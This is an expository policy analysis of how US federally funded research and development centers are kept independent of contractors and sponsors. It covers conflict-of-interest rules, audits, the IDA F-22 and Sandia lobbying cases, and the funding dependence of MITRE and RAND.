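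The instruction also requires each parent organization to have a conflict-of-interest policy for the whole corporation, an ethics office, regular training and an audit program. The parent must report each conflict as soon as it finds one and send the sponsor a yearly list showing how it resolved them. Staff file annual statements of their financial interests, as do executives, trustees, consultants and subcontractors' employees who can materially influence findings. The statements must list any holding worth more than $15,000 in a single company at the end of the reporting period, except publicly traded diversified mutual funds. The parent may instead check for conflicts task by task.

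A separate rule covers trustees who also sit on contractors' boards, an overlap that had worried Bell's group in 1962. The codified defense supplement, *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, bars the department from funding a center if one of its trustees or directors also sits on the board of a profit-making company under contract to the department. The ban doesn't apply if the center has a conflict policy for board members that the department has approved, so in practice the overlap is allowed under an approved policy. The department kept this rule in its rewritten version of the supplement.

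### A ceiling on staff time

The staff-year ceiling is the modern successor to the cap Congress put on defense centers' funding in 1964. Each year's defense appropriations act limits how many "staff years of technical effort" the department may buy from its centers, with a lower limit within that total for study and analysis centers. A staff year is nominally 1,810 paid hours of work by researchers, engineers, analysts or consultants.

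The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*, a program page online in 2025, gives a ceiling of 6,053 staff years of technical work, or about 11 million hours. Study and analysis centers account for 1,148 of those staff years. The ceiling has historically been around 6,000, and sponsors usually ask for far more than they get.

The department divides the staff-year ceiling among the sponsors, reports the allocations to Congress, and can move staff years between centers during the year. Intelligence programs have separate limits. A staff year expires if the department has not fully funded it on a contract by the end of the fiscal year. The ceiling applies to work the department pays for, so a civilian agency's project at a defense center would not count against it but would still need the sponsor's approval.

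A center cannot expand its defense work beyond its share of the ceiling, however good its advice, and a conflict of interest does not automatically reduce that share. When demand exceeds the ceiling, sponsors have to choose among projects, because a new one for the department usually has to displace another. Under the instruction, sponsors are to move older work elsewhere to make room for new priorities.

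### Creating a new center

An agency that wants to create a center, or change an existing one's basic purpose, must still meet the 1984 policy letter's conditions on need, public notice and steady support. It must also notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and get its head's approval. The rewritten text calls for at least one public notice, with a request for comments, 90 days or more before the contract action. No notice is needed if a law requires the agency to act.

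Other conditions concern how the center will run:

- The government must have enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work.
- The sponsor must set up cost controls.
- The mission must be clear enough to separate the center's work from work that other contractors should do.
- The center may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation allows it.

The requirement for expertise echoes the Bell Report. This condition could be the hardest to meet in a new technical field, where the government may want a center because it lacks experts of its own.

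The regulation allows a university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm to operate a center. The Defense Department is stricter here too, since its instruction defines a parent organization as a nonprofit or educational institution.

Congress places two more restrictions on defense money. Under a permanent statute, the Defense Department, the military services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA must send Congress a report on the purpose and scope of any center created on or after June 2, 1986, and wait 60 days, before spending defense appropriations to operate it. The yearly provision that sets the staff-year ceiling is stricter. Section 8025 of the 2017 act, like its successors, bars the Defense Department from using that act's money to establish a new center, including an additional center under an organization that already runs one or a consortium of existing centers.

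While the yearly ban applies, the Defense Department cannot use the money it covers to start a center unless Congress drops the ban or makes an exception, even if the department reports to Congress and waits 60 days. It can give new work to one of its ten existing centers if the work fits the center's mission and the staff years are available. A civilian agency that uses its own appropriations, such as NIST, is not subject to the ban or the 60-day reporting requirement.

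### A sonar, two suppliers and one parent

An invented case shows how the rules work together. The Navy wants a new sonar for finding mines, and two manufacturers, Northgate and Pell, have each offered a design. A center tests both designs and advises the Navy which to buy. The Calder Institute, a nonprofit corporation, runs the center and a separate division that does research for paying clients. That division is negotiating a $2 million contract with Pell to improve a sonar Pell sells for civilian survey ships.

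The center may hold both designs because its special access exists for that purpose. The general conflict rules require an adviser in this position to sign agreements with the suppliers, promising to protect their information and use it only for the purpose they supplied it for. If someone at the center sent Northgate's drawings to Calder's other division, Calder would break its agreement with Northgate.

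The non-compete rule does not prohibit the Pell contract, because Pell is a private customer and no one is competing for a federal contract. Even if the contract were federal, the rule would not apply, because the division belongs to the parent, which is exempt.

The duty to be free from organizational conflicts applies here. Calder wants Pell's money while its center judges Pell against a rival, which creates a conflict of impaired objectivity. A firewall would not cure that conflict. But under the government-wide rules, the Navy might not find out in time, because the center's duty to disclose its own affairs does not clearly extend to negotiations by another part of Calder.

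The Defense Department's rules largely close this gap. Calder would need an exception to work for Pell, which the Navy would probably refuse, and would have to report the conflict when it found it. But if Calder were a university, it could take the contract, and the instruction would not require it to disclose it. If a civilian agency were buying the sonar through its own center, the instruction would not apply, and the outcome would depend on that agency's policies and its sponsoring agreement.

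Changing the facts brings in other rules:

| What happens | Government-wide rules | Defense Department's additions |
|---|---|---|
| The center bids to build the Navy's sonar | The non-compete rule forbids the bid | The instruction repeats the ban |
| The center writes the specification, then Calder's other division bids | The non-compete rule exempts the division, but the bid raises unequal access and biased ground rules | Calder may not use information it has only through the center to win the work |
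| A tester at the center owns $20,000 of Pell shares | Section 35.017 has no rule on staff shares; general rules on personal conflicts may apply | The tester must list the shares, unless Calder checks conflicts task by task |
| A Calder trustee joins the board of Pell, which has defense contracts | Section 35.017 has no specific rule on shared trustees | The department may not fund the center unless it has approved a conflict policy for trustees |

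These rules would not cover every influence. Suppose Calder has not approached Pell, but the center's managers think Pell would make a good client in a few years. They might soften a criticism of Pell's design without anyone telling them to. The Department of Defense definition of a conflict covers "past, present, or currently planned interests", which does not include a vague hope, so nobody would have anything to disclose.

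Know-how is just as hard to control. After months of testing, the center's engineers know which of Northgate's ideas failed. An engineer who later moves to Calder's other division might steer a project away from one of those ideas without copying a drawing or even remembering where the lesson came from. The agreement with Northgate protects its proprietary information, but Northgate would struggle to show that the engineer had used it.

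Northgate could challenge the Navy's decision if it lost to Pell and believed the center had a conflict. But it would first have to learn about Calder's dealings with Pell, and section 35.017 gives it no right to that information.

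## Have the rules kept FFRDCs independent of contractors?

A losing supplier can seldom find out whether a center had a conflict, so most of the evidence comes from government auditors and inspectors general, who have documented serious breaches. One center's president resigned in 2006 after the press reported that he was a director of a company with a stake in an aircraft his center was studying. In 2015 the operator of another center agreed to pay $4.8 million over lobbying for its own contract. The main official inquiries have not found that anyone altered a study to suit a contractor, but auditors have mostly checked whether centers had conflict policies and have rarely tested the advice itself.

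### What the auditors looked at

GAO's *Defense Research and Development* (1995) traced the outside ties of everyone who had served as a trustee of a Defense Department center in fiscal 1993. It counted more than 1,200 past and present affiliations, including 26 for one trustee. Sixteen trustees sat on the boards of two or more defense centers, 21 were retired admirals or generals, and 13 belonged to the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers that later reviewed the centers.

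GAO's broader review, *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), found that the 141 trustees had ties to 447 companies, 126 universities, and 91 federal or military organizations. Fifty-one of the company ties were to firms among the department's 100 largest prime contractors. One person was a trustee of two centers and had ties to four companies, including a major U.S. weapons maker.

These figures show that defense research was a small field and that knowledgeable trustees with no ties to industry would have been hard to find, but they don't show what the trustees did. A trustee with five company ties might have left the room for every relevant discussion or for none.

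Disclosure alone did not ensure oversight. In 1994 the Defense Department's inspector general found that every operator had an approved conflict-of-interest policy for its board and that all board members had declared their affiliations. But GAO pointed out that the contracting officers for nine of the ten centers did not personally know what those affiliations were.

The next audit, GAO's *Federal Research* (2008), looked at employees. Auditors visited eight centers sponsored by four departments, interviewed staff and read the agreements. They did not choose the centers to be representative. All four departments had rules on organizational conflicts of interest. The Defense and Energy departments also told operators what their policies on employees' personal conflicts had to cover, but the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Homeland Security did not.

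The operator of the cancer laboratory, for example, required only about 20 percent of its employees to report activities that might create a conflict, and let most of the others decide when to report. It also asked about conflicts with the company's interests, which are not always the same as the government's. GAO recommended more specific rules for staff who could influence research findings or agency decisions, and both departments agreed.

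The most favorable audit, GAO's *Federal Research* (2019), covered the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers, which three corporations run: RAND, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and CNA. Auditors compared the corporations' conflict policies with the regulation and the department's instruction, and interviewed officials and staff. All five centers' policies included key elements of the instruction.

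The centers described some safeguards. RAND checks for conflicts at the start of each task because its researchers do not know at the beginning of the year which projects they will join. IDA uses software to ask employees about their own and their household members' ties to companies in the field under study and to those companies' competitors. CNA locks employees out of its timecard system, which stops their pay, until they finish their ethics training.

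GAO also studied 22 research projects to learn why the department had commissioned them and how it used the results, but it did not check whether the findings favored anyone. Auditors would have had to redo some of the analysis, or compare a center's advice about companies it had ties to with its advice about other companies. That would be expensive, and few people could do it for classified work.

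The conflicts that the centers described to GAO were also easy to resolve. A RAND employee inherited stock in the middle of a project and sold it. Another left a project because a spouse did commercial work in the same area. CNA moved an employee whose spouse worked for the Navy. Each case involved one person, and none involved a client that the corporation wanted to keep, which would be much harder to give up.

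Staff at each center also said they try to resolve a potential conflict before it becomes one they must report. That is sensible, but it means a sponsor may not learn how often potential conflicts arise or which companies they involve.

### The admiral and the F-22

The best-known conflict of interest at an FFRDC arose at IDA, which already had a conflict policy approved by the Defense Department. In May 2006 IDA finished a study comparing the cost of buying 60 F-22 fighters under a three-year contract with the cost of buying them a year at a time. On July 25 the *Washington Post* reported that IDA's president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, was a director of EDO, which supplied parts for the aircraft. The watchdog group POGO put his holdings in EDO at 31,787 shares and stock options in *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"*. Three senators asked for an investigation.

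The resulting report, the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006), found that Blair joined EDO's board in October 2002, the same month he came to IDA as a senior fellow. He joined the board of Tyco, another F-22 supplier, in March 2003, and kept both seats when he became IDA's president that November. EDO made the missile launchers in the F-22's internal bays. Its work accounted for less than 0.5 percent of government spending on the F-22, and its 2005 launcher contract made up less than 3 percent of its own sales. Tyco's share was even smaller.

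Blair sat on a senior group that reviewed the first of IDA's two F-22 studies while it was under way. That study, finished in August 2005, estimated the program's cost. For the second, the comparison of contracts, he signed the order that started the work, as he did for about 300 studies a year, then received progress reports and read the result.

The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General concluded that Blair had broken IDA's conflict rules by failing to withdraw from all matters connected with its F-22 work, but that this had no effect on either study. Six analysts who worked on both studies said he gave them no substantive guidance. They agreed that nobody had changed the second study's conclusions and that the savings it reported matched their working papers.

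I trust that finding, with some reservations. Investigators relied on documents and interviews with Blair and ten other witnesses, and describe no attempt to recalculate the costs. The analysts were vouching for their own work. Blair had also told the *Post* that he was heavily involved in the study as chairman of an internal review committee, though he later testified that he had confused the two studies and misremembered his role. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway* reports that an IDA researcher told a Senate hearing the second study had found the Air Force's estimate of savings too high, a result that someone trying to help an F-22 supplier would not have wanted.

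The policy failed when someone had to act on a disclosure. Blair listed both boards on his annual forms from 2003 to 2006. By his account, he and the committee that chose him as president agreed that he would withdraw from studies concerning EDO, but he decided for himself which studies those were. He consulted nobody at IDA about the first F-22 study. He reasoned that it would not directly affect EDO's business or examine the company separately, and that as president he was responsible for the quality of important work. He did recognize a conflict when a study was about an EDO product. In December 2005 he withdrew from a study of equipment for jamming roadside bombs because EDO also made such equipment.

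IDA was badly placed to correct Blair, its president. Under its handbook, regular employees generally could not hold such directorships, but he held two. Each year IDA's general counsel summarized the trustees' disclosures and sent the summary to the chairman of the board and to Blair himself. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General judged IDA's oversight insufficient to detect or correct his failure to withdraw.

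Blair left EDO's board, gave his shares to charity and surrendered his options, and he resigned from IDA in September 2006. The inspector general made no recommendations, but the Defense Department's lawyers reviewed the policies at all its centers. According to GAO, they thought the policies were adequate but needed revision. In January 2007 the department issued a standard policy covering gifts, outside activities and financial interests, and required yearly financial statements from staff who could influence findings. Much of the current set of rules for individuals therefore dates from the response to Blair's conflict of interest, which a newspaper had made public.

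### Sandia lobbies for its owner's contract

The Sandia case involved an organization's plan rather than one person's misjudgment. Sandia Corporation, a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, ran Sandia National Laboratories for the Department of Energy under a contract worth about $2.4 billion a year. The contract was due to end in September 2012, and the department could extend it or invite other companies to compete for it.

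The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014) reports that in 2009 Sandia formed a "Contract Strategy Team" and used three consultants, one of them a firm run by a former member of Congress. Notes from a meeting with that firm record advice that Lockheed Martin lobby Congress aggressively "but keep a low profile". The team listed people who could influence the energy secretary, Steven Chu, and worked out who should approach them.

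Sandia then carried out parts of the plan. Senior officials from the laboratory and Lockheed Martin met the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that oversees Sandia. A senior laboratory official also discussed the contract with a member of New Mexico's congressional delegation. Their message was that competition would be disruptive and that keeping the same team would serve the country better. As far as investigators could determine, the laboratory paid for all this with money from its government contract.

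As a fallback, the team planned for Sandia to help Lockheed Martin win any competition the department held, "including attempting to influence the evaluation criteria". Such influence would have been a clear case of biased ground rules.

Sandia replied that section 35.017 allowed it to show that it was meeting the department's needs, and that any contractor hoping to keep a long relationship would do the same. This argument has some merit, because the sponsor's review before each renewal depends on information from the center. Investigators accepted that Sandia could propose ways to run the laboratory more efficiently, but they objected to it using public money on a campaign to persuade Congress and officials not to hold a competition.

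Sandia's own legal counsel had also warned in 2004 that neither the laboratory nor its sponsor could tolerate "even the suspicion" that it was using contract funds to help in a competition. Yet in a 2010 email, a Sandia official cited the 1998 and 2003 extensions as precedents for using operating funds in this way.

The inspector general found that Sandia appeared to have violated a federal law against using appropriated money to lobby for a contract. According to the Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015), the company agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle the matter. By then Lockheed Martin had kept the laboratory well past 2012. In March 2014 the Energy Department announced another noncompetitive extension, for two years with an option for a third, while it prepared to hold a competition.

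The inquiry shows a center's staff treating their parent company's commercial interest as their own. It examined lobbying and not Sandia's research, so it offers no evidence on whether scientific advice was biased. The lobbying was discovered only because an earlier inspection of consulting contracts led the department's field office to look through Sandia's documents. The Defense Department would not have allowed a company like Lockheed Martin to be a center's parent, but a nonprofit operator also wants its contract renewed and could be tempted to lobby in the same way.

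### Operators that want other clients

An operator's outside work can compromise a center without anyone breaking a rule. The Defense Department has gone back and forth on how much to allow. In the early 1970s, when research budgets were falling, it encouraged centers to find other work. A 1976 department report noted that centers that hadn't done so had become inefficient and suffered from poor morale as they shrank. But it recommended that systems engineering centers stick to defense work, and that MITRE set up a separate organization for everything else.

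GAO found that by the mid-1990s, seven of the eight organizations that ran defense centers, all but IDA, also did other work. This work made up about 3 percent of CNA's total effort, 11 percent of MITRE's and 32 percent of RAND's. The Defense Department could supervise outside work done within a center because that work went through the center's contract, but the department had no such control over the operators' other divisions.

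MITRE's solution was the most drastic. After the Defense Department refused its proposal for an affiliate to handle commercial and other non-FFRDC work, MITRE's trustees decided to split the corporation. In 1996 the outside work went to a new company, Mitretek Systems, with its own trustees and officers. Neither company could subcontract to the other, so that defense project staff and their knowledge would not pass to Mitretek.

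The split also removed most of an adviser's reason to favor the other side of the business, which a firewall does not do. But MITRE split to satisfy its sponsor, and no general rule required other operators to do the same. RAND kept its outside divisions, which were a much larger part of its business. MITRE now does work outside its centers again, so the split did not permanently settle the question of its independence.

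In 1995 the Air Force was very reluctant to let the Aerospace Corporation set up an affiliate for outside work. Aerospace then proposed to merge with SAIC, a large defense contractor. The Air Force opposed the merger, as did companies that had routinely shared confidential information with Aerospace. The merger did not go ahead.

The companies' reaction is some of the best evidence that independence matters to the people whose secrets a center holds. They had been willing to show Aerospace their designs while it had no commercial owner, but they objected when it was about to join a potential competitor, before anyone had misused their information. Contractors had reacted the same way to TRW's ownership of the Space Technologies Laboratory in the 1950s.

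### Are the centers taking work from private firms?

Companies' second complaint is that centers use their protected position to take on work that others could do. A task force led by Gordon England gave the strongest official version of this complaint in *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Federally Funded Research* (1997). The report noted that no commercial space industry existed when the Air Force created Aerospace, and that few people outside the early centers practiced operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations. By the 1990s, airlines, factories and car rental firms were using it.

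The task force accepted that the centers did high-quality work but concluded that much of it no longer needed an FFRDC. It cited a review by the Defense Department's inspector general, which found that for 223 of 229 projects, sponsors had not adequately justified giving the work to a center without competition. A center may still have been the right choice for some of those projects.

Part of the trouble was that some sponsors used circular reasoning. They argued that no other organization could replace a center because none had the same long relationship with the sponsor, but only the incumbent could have that relationship. Definitions of each center's "core" work did little to help. The Army told the task force that any work assigned for the year to its Arroyo Center, which RAND runs, was core work by definition. When the department ordered sponsors to identify work that did not belong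 at their centers, those GAO spoke to reported little or none.

Such loose definitions also make "mission creep" hard to detect. Lincoln Laboratory's mission, for example, was to carry out research and development "pertinent to national defense", which excludes very little. Gallo notes that mission creep can involve new clients as well as new subjects, and that departments limit it differently. The Energy Department requires an in-depth review when a science laboratory's work for others passes a set level, while Congress relies on the staff-year ceiling for defense centers.

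England's task force wanted the Defense Department to redefine each center's work narrowly, open the rest to competition, and close any center left with too little work to sustain it. Paul Kaminski, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, rejected nearly all of this in a letter printed with England's report. He said the task force had misunderstood the purpose of an FFRDC, which was never limited to work that nobody else could do. The regulation supports him on this. Kaminski added that companies already did most of the department's research and development, and that the centers under review received less than 3 percent of the money.

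Kaminski's main argument was about conflicts of interest. The department used centers to judge the value, cost and risk of new technology because the centers could see confidential information from many companies. A firm might do any one piece of that work well, but dividing it among firms would damage a center's position as a trusted adviser. Kaminski was defending his own department's practice, and the senior officials who supported him were the centers' customers. But the companies that opposed the Aerospace merger shared his worry, even though they had no stake in protecting the department.

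Industry argues that companies can be independent too. In 2012 the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, said that private firms were at least as good at systems engineering as the centers. According to Gallo, the council said that conflicts of interest had once been a good reason to prefer a center, but that a 2009 law on weapons buying had led to a sizable number of engineering firms without such conflicts. The council's members stood to gain from the work. The council conceded that FFRDCs had laboratories and test facilities that neither the government nor its commercial contractors could match.

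The task force had heard a similar argument from the management consultancy McKinsey and the computer services firm Perot Systems, which said they often had long relationships with clients and saw their sensitive data. But keeping a client's own secrets is easier than keeping those of companies competing to sell to that client. These suppliers did not choose the adviser, and each has reason to fear that its rivals will gain from what the adviser learns. A private firm could still do the job if it gave up selling to or working for any of the suppliers, but it would then be accepting many of the restrictions that define an FFRDC.

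The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the department, came close to a compromise in 2016. In a passage that Gallo quotes, it said that companies could now provide most of the technical services that once came only from a center, but that there were still sound reasons to use centers in many cases, including avoiding conflicts, handling competitors' confidential information and drawing on long experience. These reasons are convincing when a center compares rival designs, but much weaker for a general study of management or strategy that needs no company's secrets. A sponsor that sends such a study to a center should have to give another reason.

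## Have FFRDCs stayed independent of the agencies that fund them?

FFRDCs have stayed only partly independent of the agencies that fund them. Centers have sometimes contradicted their sponsors, and sponsors have sometimes responded by cutting a center's budget or replacing its operator. RAND survived its worst dispute with the Air Force largely because it had other customers. MITRE would find it much harder to survive such a dispute because it gets nearly all its money through its centers.

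People also disagree about whether a center should be independent of its sponsor at all. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers* (1995) argues that centers should be "closely integrated with their sponsor" and free of interests that might conflict with the sponsor's. The centers' managers told the board's task force that they should face no pressure to conform to the official position of either government or industry. The Office of Technology Assessment offered a middle position, in which a center commits itself to its sponsor's objectives but "not always the policies". For example, an Air Force center should want to deter an attack on the United States but be free to conclude that a proposed bomber would do little to deter one.

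### The sponsor's levers

The sponsor's most routine power is over what a center works on. According to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022), a defense sponsor approves every project before it goes on contract. In the 1990s, an under secretary, an assistant secretary or the head of an agency typically approved the study plan. A sponsor can therefore avoid an unwelcome finding by never commissioning the study, and nobody outside would notice.

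Some centers have won a little freedom to choose their own research. When the University of Rochester took over the Center for Naval Analyses in 1967, it insisted that 23 percent of the center's budget go to research the center had proposed. Other centers have used the fees they charge on top of their costs to pay for a small amount of independent work.

A sponsor can also influence who sees the results. Section 35.017 gives a center no general right to publish, and sponsoring agreements do not have to address publication. Whether a center can publish depends on its contract, the sponsor's policies and whether the material is classified. Secrecy makes abuse hard to detect because outsiders cannot tell whether the government is withholding a report to protect a weapon or to protect an official.

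IDA had an early dispute over this kind of control. The Pentagon set up IDA in 1956 to support its Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which judged the armed services' competing claims about their weapons. The group's board reviewed finished studies and arranged their distribution, and its research director also headed the IDA division that did the studies. After Congressman Chester Holifield investigated, the Pentagon and IDA separated the two jobs in 1962 and removed the board from IDA's daily work. Many officers objected that the military would lose control of the studies, and a revised decision restored some of that control.

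Defense sponsors also grade their centers every year. GAO found that most do this by surveying the offices that commissioned the work, which rate the centers on topics such as responsiveness, adherence to schedule and the working relationship. One sponsor said that a score of three out of five or lower prompts a discussion about corrective action. An office may therefore be grading a center that has just told it its favored program will not work. GAO does not list willingness to disagree among the topics, although more than half of the sponsors' written justifications for avoiding competition cited the centers' independence.

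Sponsors use the grades in the review they must complete before renewing a center's agreement. Refusing to renew is a sponsor's strongest threat, but defense sponsors now seldom seem close to doing so. Every sponsor GAO examined had looked for alternatives and decided to keep its center. The Navy's contractor began with 1,645 possible replacements for the Center for Naval Analyses and narrowed them to 21. The Navy concluded that each could do part of the work but none could do all of it. The threat was more credible in earlier decades, since the Defense Department dropped 15 centers between 1968 and 1995.

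Sponsors can also use limits on staff time to influence which projects an FFRDC takes on. Because demand exceeds the staff-year ceiling, a sponsor can turn down an awkward project for lack of hours without having to criticize it.

Finally, the sponsor can cut a center's funding. The Defense Science Board pointed out that no center had a guaranteed annual budget and that more than 90 percent of defense centers' funding came from individual programs and projects. An unhappy program office could send its next project elsewhere. A 1976 Defense Department review found that abrupt cuts, especially late in the fiscal year, had led to layoffs and low morale and had made it harder for centers to keep good staff.

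### How dependent are MITRE and RAND?

In fiscal 2024, MITRE's six centers spent $2.40 billion of federal research money and RAND's four spent $235 million, according to *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The National Security Engineering Center, a defense center, accounted for about 60 percent of MITRE's total. NCSES's *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026) gives the figures for fiscal 2025.

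| Center | Main sponsor | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MITRE** | | **2,399** | **2,254** | **−6%** |
| National Security Engineering Center | Defense | 1,432 | 1,494 | +4% |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs and others | 281 | 202 | −28% |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Homeland Security | 250 | 162 | −35% |
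| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Health and Human Services | 249 | 188 | −24% |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Transportation | 164 | 178 | +9% |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | NIST | 24 | 30 | +26% |
| **RAND** | | **235** | **236** | **+1%** |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | 78 | 57 | −27% |
| National Defense Research Institute | Defense | 71 | 79 | +11% |
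| Project AIR FORCE | Air Force | 48 | 55 | +15% |
| Arroyo Center | Army | 38 | 46 | +21% |

The two operators depend on these sums to very different degrees. MITRE's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report total revenue of $2.47 billion for 2024, and federal research money at its centers equaled about 97 percent of that. MITRE's accounts follow the calendar year, but the comparison seems fair because the agency totals from its audit, as listed in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 354884*, match the government's research figures almost exactly for several departments. The Defense Department alone supplied about half of MITRE's revenue.

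RAND is less exposed to any one sponsor. According to Impala, an online database of nonprofits, RAND's 2024 operating budget was about $445.7 million. Its four centers account for a little over half of that, and no single center for much more than a sixth. RAND may depend on the government more than these figures suggest, because federal agencies can also hire it outside its centers. Three of the four centers also answer to parts of the same department. Still, an angry sponsor could hurt RAND without closing it.

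MITRE could not absorb the loss of its defense center. At the end of 2024 it held $147 million in cash, about three weeks of operating expenses, although it could also borrow. According to Impala's *The MITRE Corporation*, pay and benefits make up 80 percent of its expenses, so a large cut would soon lead to layoffs. Managers who know this have reason to be careful with the Pentagon even without an explicit threat.

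MITRE gets some protection from having several sponsors, since the Defense Department cannot close the MITRE center that works on air traffic control. Some operators lack this protection. In 2024, the Center for Naval Analyses got all of its $100 million in federal research money from the Defense Department, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory got all of its $2.6 billion from NASA.

### RAND and the Air Force fall out

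RAND's dispute with the Air Force over the B-70 is the clearest case of a center being penalized for an unwelcome view. RAND did not support the Air Force's position on the B-70, a supersonic bomber that the Air Force badly wanted. In 1961 the Air Force's displeasure led to RAND's budget being cut in half, to $7 million. The money was back in the Defense Department's budget by the time it went to Congress, but the Office of Technology Assessment describes the cut as the start of a long and difficult period between RAND and the Air Force.

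Not all of the decline in RAND's Air Force work was punishment for the B-70 study. The Air Force had long found RAND unresponsive, according to RAND's own official history. It also thought of RAND as something like its lawyer, and disliked how much work RAND was doing for the secretary of defense, who was often on the other side of arguments about weapons and budgets. The Army was reducing support for its own centers in the same years.

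RAND's Air Force work still declined steeply. In 1963 RAND had about 1,100 employees, perhaps 900 of them on Air Force work. Ten years later it had about 1,000, with only 400 or so on Air Force work. RAND survived the decline with only about a tenth fewer staff because other clients had replaced much of the lost work, though having those clients had also helped to sour its relationship with the Air Force.

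Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, worried that RAND was becoming a captive of its client. He called RAND the "loyal opposition" and himself the "disloyal opposition". Kahn was by then running a competing institute, but his complaint illustrates how a center can occasionally annoy its sponsor and still avoid the most important arguments.

### The Army gets rid of a director

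The Army went further than the Air Force. Its main analysis center was the Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins University ran under a physicist named Ellis Johnson. By 1961 the Army wanted Johnson gone. Johns Hopkins refused to remove him, so the two agreed to end their contract, and the Army set up a new organization, the Research Analysis Corporation.

On September 1, 1961, the new corporation took over the old office's research program, staff, equipment and leases. Employees kept their salaries and conditions. A senior staff member joked that the corporation's initials, RAC, stood for "Relax and Cooperate". Johnson did not join the corporation and some employees resigned, but the work went on much as before.

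The Office of Technology Assessment does not explain what Johnson had done to lose the Army's confidence, so this doesn't prove that the Army was suppressing a finding. It does show how little protection an operator can offer. Johns Hopkins was wealthy, had plenty of other income, and stood by its director, but the Army could still take the center away. About a decade later, the Army told RAC it would stop supporting it as a federal research center. RAC sold itself to a private company, and the Army replaced it with an agency of its own.

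In 1967 the Navy complained that studies from the Center for Naval Analyses, then run by the Franklin Institute, were late, unrealistic and not good enough. It chose the University of Rochester as the new operator. Rochester obtained money for the center's own research, wider distribution of the center's studies and a more prominent place for the center's director in the Navy's deliberations. An operator has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the sponsor needs someone to take over and the operator can still refuse.

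### Who is the sponsor, and whom does it want judged?

A center can criticize a program more easily when its sponsor doesn't run that program. For example, IDA doubted the Air Force's F-22 savings. IDA's sponsor was in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so the finding was unwelcome to the Air Force but not necessarily to the people who renewed IDA's agreement.

The Defense Science Board reported that Congress had insisted that an organization with no financial ties to the armed services carry out one center's work. The Defense Department also restricted two centers' dealings with individual services to avoid conflicts within the department. Such arrangements keep an office from controlling the budget of the center that examines it, though they do not make the center independent of the government.

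### The end of the JASON contract

In 2019 the Pentagon ended a contract under which MITRE administered JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who had advised the government on technical questions since 1960. JASON is not an FFRDC. Its members choose their own colleagues and have jobs elsewhere, so they depend on the government much less than a center's employees do. But they needed a contract to get security clearances, briefings and payment for their studies, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office controlled it.

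The department presented the decision as a way to save money. Critics suspected that officials had tired of skeptical advice, but there is no public evidence that a particular study provoked the decision. It also affected other agencies that ordered JASON studies through the same contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, then issued its own contract so that the group could continue.

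JASON's members were in no danger of losing their livelihoods, and they were probably as personally independent as advisers can be. But one office could still stop the arrangement, and JASON survived, as RAND did, because of a second customer.

### The cuts of 2025

The cuts that followed the change of administration in January 2025 had little to do with the centers' findings. Three of MITRE's civilian centers together spent $228 million less federal research money in fiscal 2025 than the year before, while its defense center spent $62 million more. The defense center's share of MITRE's total rose from 60 to 66 percent, making MITRE more dependent on one department.

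RAND's total hardly changed, because growth at its three defense centers made up for the drop at its Homeland Security center. Homeland Security's total spending at FFRDCs fell by 22 percent, with large drops at both MITRE's and RAND's centers. That pattern fits a change in the department's priorities better than a grudge against either operator.

Some cuts closely followed changes in policy. In August 2024, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency hired RAND to study how climate change might affect the country's critical functions, under a task worth up to $2.6 million. The task's title cited President Biden's executive order on climate change, which President Trump revoked on the first day of his second term. The contract database HigherGov shows that the agency moved the end date from March 2026 to February 7, 2025, leaving about half of the possible value unused. HigherGov lists no reason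 for the change, but the timing suggests that the revocation prompted it. The government is entitled to change its priorities, and canceling a study is not the same as altering its conclusions, but a sponsor can stop a study before it reaches any.

In April 2025, MITRE told Virginia officials that it would lay off 442 people in McLean after the government canceled more than $28 million of the company's contracts.

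That month MITRE also nearly lost the funding for its public list of software flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which it runs through its Homeland Security center. The list gives each known flaw a standard number so that software companies and security teams worldwide can refer to the same flaw. On April 15, MITRE warned the program's board that its contract would expire the next day. The cybersecurity agency extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months.

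After the scare, some of the program's board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, because they thought it unwise for a service used worldwide to rely on one government sponsor. In September 2025 the cybersecurity agency replied that the program should stay in public hands, though it was considering more varied sources of funding. Nobody had accused MITRE of bias or poor work, but the program's users discovered that a service they treated as permanent had about a day's funding left. Researchers halfway through a study of an AI model would be in the same position if their access broker's sponsor let a contract lapse.

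### Too much supervision, or too little?

The Energy Department's critics think it controls its laboratories far too closely. In 2013 three think tanks that rarely agree, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made this criticism in a joint report. As Gallo recounts, they complained that a long chain of officials approved and rechecked decisions that research teams and laboratory managers should have made themselves. The department kept hundreds of employees at the laboratories to do this. The think tanks wanted the government to set the overall direction, let the laboratories decide how to do the work, and punish a laboratory that failed without imposing new rules on the others.

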